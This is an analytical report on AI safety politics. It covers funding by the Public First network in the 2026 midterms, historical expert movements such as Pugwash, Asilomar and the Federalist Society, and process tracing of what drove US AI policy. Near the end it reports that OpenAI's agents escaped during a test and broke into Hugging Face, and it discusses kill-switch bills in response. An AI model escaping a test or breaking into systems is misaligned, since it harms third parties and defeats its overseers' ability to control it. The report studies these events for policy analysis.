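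Public First did spend money on Republicans, however. It supported Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed legislation on AI and nuclear risks and in November joined two Democrats in publishing the outline of an AI proposal. A reader of Transformer made the opposite complaint, that the network had supported conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety. If that's true, the winning Republicans it supported may not vote for its policies.

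Republican and Democratic voters held fairly similar views on AI before the campaign. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2025, about half of each party said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A Gallup survey the same year found that roughly four in five Republicans and nearly nine in ten Democrats wanted the government to keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development. Both surveys came before most of the election spending, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

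In the NBC exit poll at the 2026 election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites another exit-poll finding, that 56% considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Neither figure is broken down by party. The industry and its Democratic opponents may have done the most to make AI a partisan issue, since many Democrats campaigned against data centres and the Republicans' technology donors. Voters could divide along party lines on AI even if Public First split its money equally between the parties.

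It is unclear whether the network serves Anthropic's interests. Public First opposes the broad preemption that Amodei has called "too blunt", and the laws it defends largely match practices Anthropic already follows. But those laws also bind Anthropic, and restricting all large developers would be an odd way for it to gain an advantage over the others. A better test would be a rule that Anthropic opposed and Public First supported, but the midterms offered no obvious case. Opponents can still use the connection, as they did when they accused Bores of being beholden to billionaires.

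### The donors nobody can name

When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public sees only the name of the non-profit, which does not have to disclose its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs this way. The only disclosed gift to Public First Action was Anthropic's $20 million, which the company had ruled out using for federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whose names were not public.

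The condition on Anthropic's gift also restricts Public First Action less than it seems to. The group can spend Anthropic's money on polling, salaries and advertisements about issues, which frees other donors' money for elections.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of policy. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such secrecy is common in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group whose first policy priority is accountability and transparency from AI companies. Leading the Future disclosed more at the time, because its super PACs named their donors directly. Its non-profit, Build American AI, did not name its donors. Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

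Some donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employer who opposes regulation. But a legislator deciding whether to trust Public First would learn more from a full list of its donors than from its win rate. If the list showed money from sources other than AI companies and the effective altruist network, publishing it would also be the group's best answer to the charge that it serves Anthropic.

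### What the new majorities may change

Democratic control changes what Congress is likely to discuss. Committees can summon company executives and demand documents without the president's agreement, and Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They have not settled who will lead the investigation. In October, Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some future committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

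Floor preemption would change the bargain that divided the groups in June. If stronger state laws survive, the safety groups and their allies give up almost nothing, but companies still have to follow different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, says the industry wants "a harmonized national approach". His group estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from higher tax revenue, but the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI. Courts would have to decide when a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits.

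Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, advised the winners to build a broad coalition because AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He has an interest in a weaker bill, but he is right about the votes. One place to build a coalition is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members from both parties launched in November. Two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, lead its more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

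Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships, so states may act before Congress does. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want a national standard, and the groups could ask for more in return. But if those laws pass only in Democratic states, a future Republican president and Congress could override them all at once.

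## What do older expert movements show about lasting influence?

Earlier groups of experts changed government policy, and some of those changes lasted for decades. Changes lasted best where the experts' allies held posts that a new government could not take away, and ended most easily where one official could cancel them alone. The evidence comes from four American cases and is skewed towards success, because historians rarely write about movements that achieved nothing.

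| Case | Who paid | Main channel | Change it met | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | The US Air Force through RAND, foundations, the businessman Cyrus Eaton | Private meetings with scientists who knew political leaders | The end of the Cold War and a president who wanted missile defences | A treaty in force until 2002 |
| Recombinant DNA | Federal research agencies | A conference, then conditions on grants | Reassuring evidence and a growing industry | Laboratory rules, but a committee without its old powers |
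| Conservative legal movement | Conservative foundations | Law schools, a membership society, judicial appointments | Three Democratic presidents | Judges appointed for life |
| Nuclear security grants | The MacArthur Foundation | Research and unofficial diplomacy | Worsening international relations and the funder's own review | Dismantled Soviet weapons and a poorer field |

### Arms control and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

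In the late 1950s, strategists at RAND, Harvard and MIT developed a theory of arms control that aimed for stability, where neither superpower would have a reason to strike first. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that these strategists were what Haas calls an epistemic community, and that they helped create the international practice of nuclear arms control. Several of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration, which founded an arms control agency in 1961.

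Their most surprising conclusion was that missile defences could be dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and defences that can stop 200. A country that waits for an attack faces all 1,000, and 800 get through. A country that strikes first and destroys 800 of its enemy's missiles on the ground faces only 200, which its defences can stop. In a crisis, both sides would have a reason to fire first. Defences would also speed up the arms race, because the cheapest response to them is to build more warheads.

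The argument was of little use unless the Soviet Union accepted it too. American scientists could make their case to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 with Eaton's money. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that the Americans persuaded influential Soviet colleagues, who then persuaded their own leaders. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study published on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks his argument step by step.

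The evidence is strongest for the first step. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans outside the main conferences. These meetings gave the Americans time to answer objections, but they depended on contacts made through Pugwash. Before 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

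Less is known about what Soviet leaders heard. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and monitored its delegates, which may have helped the American argument reach its leaders. In 1967, a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference, and political leaders noticed. But few records show scientists appealing to those leaders directly. Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials and had other reasons to want an arms control agreement.

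The case study considers two explanations about equally likely, so even in this best-known case the experts may not have been decisive. Soviet leaders may still have had hopes for missile defence, in which case the scientists' warnings probably made the difference. Or Soviet technical advisers may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, and the leaders gave up something they did not expect to need. A reader pointed out that this uncertainty fits poorly with the study's conclusion that unofficial diplomacy can have "very large effects".

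In the United States, the idea survived a change of party. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the treaty in May 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the treaty's success to its usefulness to people with different aims. Some wanted disarmament, some stability and others an advantage over the Soviet Union. Such a coalition can pass an agreement without agreeing on why it matters, but its members may later disagree about whether to keep it.

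The treaty outlasted Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Some of its intellectual founders were unhappy long before it ended. The historian James Cameron recounts that in 1985 Thomas Schelling, one of the leading theorists, complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators had lost sight of stability. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required without asking Congress, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Joining the treaty had required the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

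No immediate arms race followed the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, notes that the United States and Russia quickly negotiated the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which committed each to cut its strategic arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons in 2018 as a response to the withdrawal, but by then few American politicians were interested in restoring the ABM Treaty. A precaution is hard to defend if nothing bad happens soon after it ends, even when its supporters never expected immediate harm.

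### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease or resist antibiotics. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar. NIH and the National Science Foundation provided much of the money for the meeting.

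The participants agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier but postponed some of the hardest questions.

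NIH published guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Most of the relevant researchers worked at universities that could not afford to lose that money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tried a form of gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He had to resign as head of his department, and NIH withdrew some of his funding.

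Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. In the late 1970s, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, some of which would have made the guidelines binding on industry. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none became law. The guidelines may therefore have helped prevent a statute. Critics of the new state AI laws fear that mild rules will have the same effect.

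The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) lost its role in stages. It first relaxed the rules itself, because thousands of experiments had caused none of the feared accidents. This was consistent with the Asilomar agreement, which set out strict initial precautions to be revised as evidence accumulated. The committee then began reviewing human gene therapy trials, often in public.

The later losses had more to do with bureaucracy. In 1996 NIH director Harold Varmus proposed abolishing the RAC, partly because the Food and Drug Administration also reviewed the trials. After objections, he kept it as a forum for public discussion but took away its power to approve trials. In 1999 an 18-year-old patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then found that researchers running trials with the same kind of virus had promptly reported only 39 of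 691 serious adverse events, although its guidelines required prompt reporting.

NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019 and gave it a new name and a broader advisory role. By then universities had been running local biosafety committees for decades, so the everyday practice was much more durable than the national body that had supervised it. However, Gelsinger's case shows that a reporting rule can remain in force while many people ignore it.

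### The conservative legal movement

American conservatives spent decades building a network of lawyers that kept growing while Democrats held the White House. The political scientist Steven Teles traces this work in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). He begins with the failure of conservative law firms founded in the 1970s. These firms depended heavily on business donors, who often wanted help with a particular dispute and preferred a settlement to a long fight over principle. In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz criticised the firms in a report for the Scaife Foundation and urged conservatives to recruit talented young people and compete intellectually in the law schools.

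Foundations followed much of this advice. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at Harvard, Yale, Chicago and other universities in law and economics, which studies the costs and incentives that legal rules create. Teles describes such donors as funding many projects that might fail and backing people they trusted, without demanding quick, measurable results. The subject attracted serious scholars who were not conservative activists, which helped it gain academic respect.

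The Federalist Society provided the conservative legal movement with a network. Law students held its first national conference at Yale in April 1982, with money from conservative foundations. The society takes no official position on cases, legislation or candidates, so libertarians and social conservatives could belong without settling their disagreements. It also invites liberals to its debates. Its members acted as individuals, and many took jobs in the Reagan administration.

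When Bill Clinton became president in 1993, those members lost their government posts but still had the society, which could run student chapters, debates and lawyers' groups without access to the White House. The next Republican president could therefore choose from a larger pool of experienced conservative lawyers. In 2016 Donald Trump published lists of possible Supreme Court nominees that he had drawn up with help from Leonard Leo, a senior figure in the society. All three justices he appointed in his first term had ties to the society.

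The conservative legal movement's access to presidents has never been guaranteed. In May 2025, after a trade court ruled against his tariffs, Trump attacked Leonard Leo and blamed the Federalist Society for bad advice on judges. But he could not dismiss the judges he had already appointed, because they serve for life. The society's earlier work would continue to affect American law even if no president consulted it again.

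From 1976, a programme founded by the law professor Henry Manne taught economics to federal judges, and by 1990 about 40% of them had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) provides an unusually good test of the programme's influence by comparing judges' decisions before and after the course. After attending, judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. The study covers only one programme, not the whole movement, but it shows that a short course could change decisions for years when the people taking it already had secure and powerful jobs.

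### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

Olin's founder wanted his foundation to spend all its money and close, which it did in 2005 after years of preparation. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security was less orderly. It had funded work on international security since 1984, and one of its best results came early. Its *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* credits grants to John Steinbruner and other researchers with helping the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program win support. Congress created the programme in 1991, and through it the United States helped dismantle former Soviet weapons. Russia later ended most of the cooperation, but this did not undo the earlier destruction of submarines and missiles.

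In 2015 MacArthur adopted a much more specific goal. It wanted the international system that limits nuclear weapons to be more stable by 2025, and it wanted countries to commit by 2030 to negotiating an agreement on weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. It awarded $100.8 million through 228 grants and hired the consultancy ORS Impact to assess progress.

The evaluators found that grantees had developed credible proposals, kept dialogues going and contributed to some national policies. But the system was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, partly because of weaker American leadership and tension between governments. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to achieving the foundation's larger goals by its own deadlines. The MacArthur Foundation warned that applying these findings to the whole nuclear field would misuse them. Even so, its managing director, Valerie Chang, gave the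 lack of a clear line of sight as the foundation's reason for leaving the field, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

The decision followed from how MacArthur had defined success. No grantee could make Washington, Moscow and Tehran cooperate by 2025. Judged against that goal, grantees' work looked least promising when relations were worst, which was also when informal contacts between governments were hardest to replace. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) instead advise funders to judge an advocacy group by its skill, reputation and ability to adapt over many years, because chance and opponents affect every campaign. A funder that follows this advice avoids leaving after a run of bad luck, but may also find it easier to excuse a group that achieves nothing.

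MacArthur estimated that it had supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, mostly in the United States. It gave roughly $20 million a year. In late 2020 it announced that it would leave the field, and it spread another $30 million over about three years. Its grantees therefore had far more warning than those who lost money when FTX collapsed. Even so, John Tierney, whose Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had worked with the foundation for more than two decades, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss (Tierney, 2021, *‘A big blow’*).

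Estimates of the damage differ. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) projected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, much less than MacArthur's usual spending, because new donors such as Longview would make up part of the loss. But new donors may support different organisations, and the evaluators' later interviews suggest that many former grantees were still struggling.

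Ten organisations that MacArthur considered essential to the nuclear field shared $12.8 million in flexible final grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that all ten tried to raise replacement money and nearly half found some. Most were anxious but hopeful, while a couple thought that their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. A few grantees in a separate programme for newcomers observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of money. A field that loses its newest people can still look healthy for several years because its famous experts remain.

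The same evaluation also found that the field had produced a great deal of research but had not built public support for its policies, and that many of the same people had led it for decades. Money alone would not have fixed this. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy that, among the several programmes MacArthur was closing, the nuclear field had the most acute problems because its base of support was so small. MacArthur's newer commitment to AI, through Humanity AI, also has a fixed end.

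### Would failed movements teach the same lessons?

Anyone who studies only famous successes can mistake a common habit for a cause. If most failed movements also held conferences and had patient donors, these would not explain why a few succeeded. A historian of arms control raised this objection to the Pugwash case study. Its author replied that the aim was to learn how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve at its best, since a few large successes may account for most of its value. That is a reasonable aim, but a donor also needs to know how often such successes occur. Funding ten dialogues is much easier to justify if one in ten changes a treaty than if one in a thousand does.

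Expert influence is easier to judge when successes are compared with similar failures. Many of the experts who warned against missile defences also wanted to limit missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. These weapons threatened stability for much the same reason, and the experts made their case through many of the same channels. But the agreement on offensive weapons that Nixon signed alongside the ABM Treaty in 1972 did not restrict them, and the United States and the Soviet Union deployed thousands more warheads. The United States was ahead in this technology and its military wanted it. Access and good arguments were therefore not enough when a government expected to give up something valuable.

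An effort similar to Asilomar failed in human gene editing. In 2015 an international summit chaired by David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, concluded that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so. A Chinese court sent him to prison and most scientists condemned him, so the norm had some force. But the summit had no equivalent of NIH's control over grants, which suggests that the funding condition contributed more to Asilomar's success than the consensus did.

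It is also hard to say what Asilomar prevented. The lack of accidents could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to believe the fears had been exaggerated.

Patient funding looks less decisive when MacArthur's experience is considered alongside Olin's. Both foundations supported their fields for decades, and MacArthur's grantees had experienced people, good contacts and a large body of research. But the conservative lawyers Olin supported also had a major political party that wanted what they offered and could reward them with lifetime appointments. Liberals founded the American Constitution Society in 2001 partly on the Federalist Society's model, but copying the model did not reproduce that party support, and the society has not gained the same influence over judicial nominations.

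The MacArthur case also has a selection problem. Researchers can study it because the foundation paid for evaluations and published them. Donors that exit quietly leave much less evidence, and their grantees may be worse off. The record may therefore make both expert movements and funders' exits look more successful than they usually are.

### Where AI differs

AI may give experts much less time than these earlier movements had. A treaty came eight years after the Pugwash debates of 1964, and the Federalist Society held its first conference more than thirty years before there was a conservative majority that reliably reflected its ideas. The DNA scientists were much quicker, with less than two years between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines, but even that could be slow for AI. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute measured in early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete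 alone would grow more than 25-fold in the two years a committee might spend writing its rules.

Educating students and waiting for them to become judges or senior officials therefore has limited value if the most important decisions come within a few years. It would still be useful if progress slows or if governments have to revise their rules repeatedly. Training people who already have authority, as Manne did with judges, looks more promising for the near term. However, few AI officials have a judge's job security, as Collin Burns's dismissal from the American testing office showed.

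The other large difference is that companies employ many of the leading AI experts and own the most capable systems. In 1975 most molecular biologists worked at universities, and the federal government paid for their research. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was founded only in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. No public funder could use its grants to make the principles from the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI binding on the leading developers.

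Company employees have a form of influence that the Pugwash scientists lacked. Belfield argued that AI researchers could bargain with their employers because they were scarce and expensive to replace. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI for the American military, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, but removed that promise in February 2025. The employees had changed a decision within three months, but nothing outside the company prevented its managers from dropping the weapons promise later.

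Concentrated expertise also affects how a norm can adapt to evidence. The RAC could relax its rules with some confidence because hundreds of laboratories had done the experiments and published their results. A few companies hold much of the comparable evidence about frontier models, and the American testing office now publishes little of its own. If those companies ask for weaker precautions on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong, outsiders often won't be able to check the claim.

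## Did the groups change policy, or did events?

The groups can fairly claim that they had people, tests and draft rules ready when politicians wanted them, but events better explain why politicians wanted them when they did. In 2026, a new hacking model and a break-in by OpenAI's agents each set off a burst of activity in Washington, much of it built on older work. Companies and their allies then strongly influenced how much became compulsory.

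### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why governments adopted AI safety policies and why those policies returned after 2025. The first is that the groups brought this about through their research, placements and campaigns. The second is that it was caused by focusing events, which are sudden, visible incidents that push a problem up the political agenda. The third is that governments chose measures that the leading companies found useful or at least tolerable. The fourth is that politicians were following the voters.

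| Explanation | What a researcher should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' work | Officials used an institute's text, tests or staff, which existed before the decision | Officials had the same option without the groups |
| Focusing events | Officials changed their position soon after the event | The change began before the event |
| Company interests | Companies asked for the measure, or it became weaker after they objected | The measure passed intact despite their opposition |
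| Public opinion | Voters' concern rose first, and politicians facing elections moved early | Concern was flat, or rose only afterwards |

More than one explanation can be true. An incident may open what Kingdon called a policy window, an institute may supply the bill, and a company may then get the penalties removed. It therefore helps to ask separately why a government acted at all, why it acted then, and why it chose that measure.

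### How process tracing works

Researchers use process tracing to test a causal story about a single case against documents, dates and testimony. They list the steps in the story, for example that an institute publishes a proposal, a congressional aide reads it and puts it into a bill, and legislators keep it there. Each step should have left some evidence, and so should the steps in any rival story. The case study of the Pugwash Conferences used this approach.

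Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes the "hoop test", which a claim must pass to stay in consideration. The claim that an institute's report inspired a bill passes only if the drafters could have seen the report before they finished. Passing the test proves little, because the drafters could also have seen hundreds of other reports.

A claim that passes a "smoking-gun test" is nearly proven. For example, the claim that an institute changed a policy would pass if an email showed an aide sending the institute's text to the drafting lawyers and asking them to use it. Failing to find such an email would weaken the claim much less than finding one would strengthen it, since most such emails never become public.

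### An illustrative example: who supplied the definition?

Suppose a new law requires developers to report "containment failures", and an institute claims it supplied the definition of that term. Before reading the law, a researcher puts the odds that the claim is true at 1 to 3, a 25% probability.

She then finds that the law and a report the institute published a year earlier share the same unusual definition. If the institute supplied the definition, she puts the chance of such a match at only 60%, because drafters often rewrite what they receive. If it did not, she puts the chance at 5%. The match is 12 times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 3 by 12 gives 12 to 3, or 4 to 1, so she now thinks the claim is 80% likely.

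Later she learns that the institute had copied the definition from a company's safety framework, which the drafters also had. She raises her estimate of the chance of a match without the institute's help from 5% to 30%. The match is now only two times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so the odds that the claim is true become 2 to 3 and its probability falls to 40%.

The percentages are personal judgements, and another researcher might choose different ones, but writing them down at least shows where researchers disagree. The example also shows why matching wording is weaker evidence when everyone in a field reads the same few documents.

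### Why was CAISI ready in spring 2026?

CAISI, the renamed American testing office, was available when Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and the White House began to reconsider its policy. Did earlier work by institutes make that possible?

The claim passes two hoop tests, which are conditions that must hold for it to be true. First, CAISI needed staff and company agreements before Mythos appeared, and it had both. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration. A new office could hardly have matched CAISI's record of evaluations in a month. Second, the institutes had to have contributed something. ARC's tests of GPT-4 were an early trial of the method, and ARC's founder led CAISI's work on AI safety.

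Neither test separates the institutes' contribution from that of the Biden officials who founded the office or the companies that agreed to cooperate. Conclusive evidence would be a memo from that spring in which an official recommended CAISI because of something an institute had built or written, but no such memo is public. The closest document is an early draft of Trump's executive order, which would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The draft shows that officials thought of CAISI when they needed a tester, but not why.

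The timing suggests that the announcement of Mythos changed policy more than the groups did. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift in Washington to the announcement, and AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* says the administration was "caught flat-footed" by it. Supporters of CAISI had argued their case for more than a year without changing the White House's position. But Mythos did not determine what officials would do. AEI recalls that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, contradicted Kevin Hassett on the same evening that he compared model testing to drug approval.

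Company interests help to explain what came next. Axios reported that Dario Amodei met Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 17 April. The draft order would also have made developers of the most powerful systems report to the government. The technology industry's allies in the administration lobbied against it, calling it a copy of Biden's order, and Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute. The order he signed on 2 June was voluntary. But the industry did not oppose all testing. In mid-May some of its members were still hoping for federal guidance on it, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

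The signed order also gave CAISI a smaller role than the draft had, by putting the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of the classified tests (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If CAISI had never existed, the government could probably have given all the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA).

Transformer also reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that Britain's institute found and none that CAISI found. It still considers CAISI's experts among the best in Washington, but Transformer shares its main funder with many of the institutes that would get some of the credit.

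The institutes' earlier work probably made CAISI a quicker and more competent option than it would otherwise have been. That work does not explain why the White House changed its mind in May, and it did not secure the leading role for CAISI.

### What the attack on Hugging Face changed

The timing is clearer for the break-in at Hugging Face. The company disclosed it on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own agents had done it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress introduced three bills on frontier AI within two days of that admission and a fourth in September.

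| Bill | Announced | Main duty | Signs of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July | Give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release | Senator Mark Warner showed his plans to a reporter before introducing it |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports | A public draft from early June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Keep the ability to slow or shut down a model | A June bill on incident reporting by one of its sponsors |
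| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill on AI agents | 3 September | Follow new security standards | None known |

Warner introduced his bill on the same day as OpenAI's statement, as part of a wider package, so he could not have written it in response. Axios had seen the package in advance (*Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the bill would not require government approval before a release or oblige a company to fix what the NSA found.

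The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July, but it grew out of a draft by Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June. So the draft's rule on reporting a loss of control, the provision that best fits the Hugging Face attack, was written more than a month before the attack.

The Kill Switch Act looks most like a direct response to events. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors cite both the attack and the export controls that had taken Mythos and Fable offline in June. But the bill might not have covered the attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and used an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill applies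 to systems offered to third parties. This gap suggests that the bill was probably not drafted to prevent a repeat.

The sponsors may have had most of the text before 21 July and then added the attack to their argument. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions that Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor, had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents the previous month. Lieu, the Democratic sponsor, later argued that the June export controls showed the need for a proper procedure, because Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument".

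The bills' authorship is harder to establish than their dates. Five advocacy groups endorsed the Kill Switch Act, among them ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), but a group can endorse a bill without helping to draft it. There is stronger evidence that Fathom contributed to the June draft, which uses its term "Independent Verification Organizations" for licensed auditors. OpenAI may have had some influence too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the company published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. That timing is consistent with influence but does not prove it.

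The groups complained about the text, which suggests that they did not control it. ARI stated its position in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The attack immediately gave sponsors a new argument for bills they already wanted. Jay Obernolte said it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. On 31 July dozens of campaign groups and academics asked Congress to investigate. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry only on 10 September, more than seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties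 question OpenAI* links the senators' concern partly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two days earlier.

On 26 August the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a review of the attack, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that ten House members from both parties used the review in a letter urging their leaders to act. The letter is the clearest documented use of an institute's work in this episode. The evaluators gave the lawmakers facts to cite, but several signatories had already been sponsoring AI bills before the review.

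Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. According to thezvi, three of the five witnesses came from the AI safety field: METR's president, the head of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation, and he argued for making developers pay for damage their systems cause, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

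The attention had not produced a new federal law by the end of November. When the ten House members released their letter, the House was about to recess until after the midterms, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *‘We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike’*. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

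### Did voters push politicians to act?

American voters were worried about AI well before 2026. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That was almost the same share as in 2023 and 2024, but well above the 37% of 2021. Concern was high and steady while the Trump administration rejected Biden's approach, so it can't by itself explain why the administration reversed course.

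People can worry about a subject without voting on it. Thezvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who reported after Coxon's resignation that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same results, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% thought the same of AI causing widespread job losses within five to ten years. These figures are a rough guide without the exact questions and interview dates.

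In the November exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but this doesn't necessarily mean the issue had become voters' top concern. People can easily call a subject important when they are asked about it alone and don't have to rank it against others.

Polls commissioned by advocacy groups need to be read with particular care. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems, but the press release did not include the question's wording. The wording matters because few people would object to an off switch if the question mentioned no drawbacks.

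The jump in voters' priorities came too late to cause the White House's reversal in May or the bills of July. It better explains the letters and hearings of September. Politicians can also act on what they expect voters to care about, and by July Warner had already made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

### What larger studies have measured

Studying many cases avoids some of the problems of studying one dramatic year, but most of this research measures attention or access, which are easier to count than influence. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2021) found in the *2021 AI Index Report* that mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–18 and the next one. The increase came years before ChatGPT and the public alarm of 2023, but the count does not show who had interested members of Congress in the subject.

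*How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), the largest study of hearings, covers every subject, not just AI. Ban, Park and You collected records of more than 750,000 witnesses at about 74,000 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, and found that partisan considerations affected how much committees relied on outsiders and whom they invited. An invitation may therefore reflect what a committee's leaders already think. Hawley was investigating OpenAI before METR's president testified, so the testimony cannot have persuaded him to start.

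The campaign group Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and found that companies and their trade groups had hired about 85% of them. A disclosure form that mentions AI need not concern safety, and many of these lobbyists were probably working on subsidies, copyright or government contracts.

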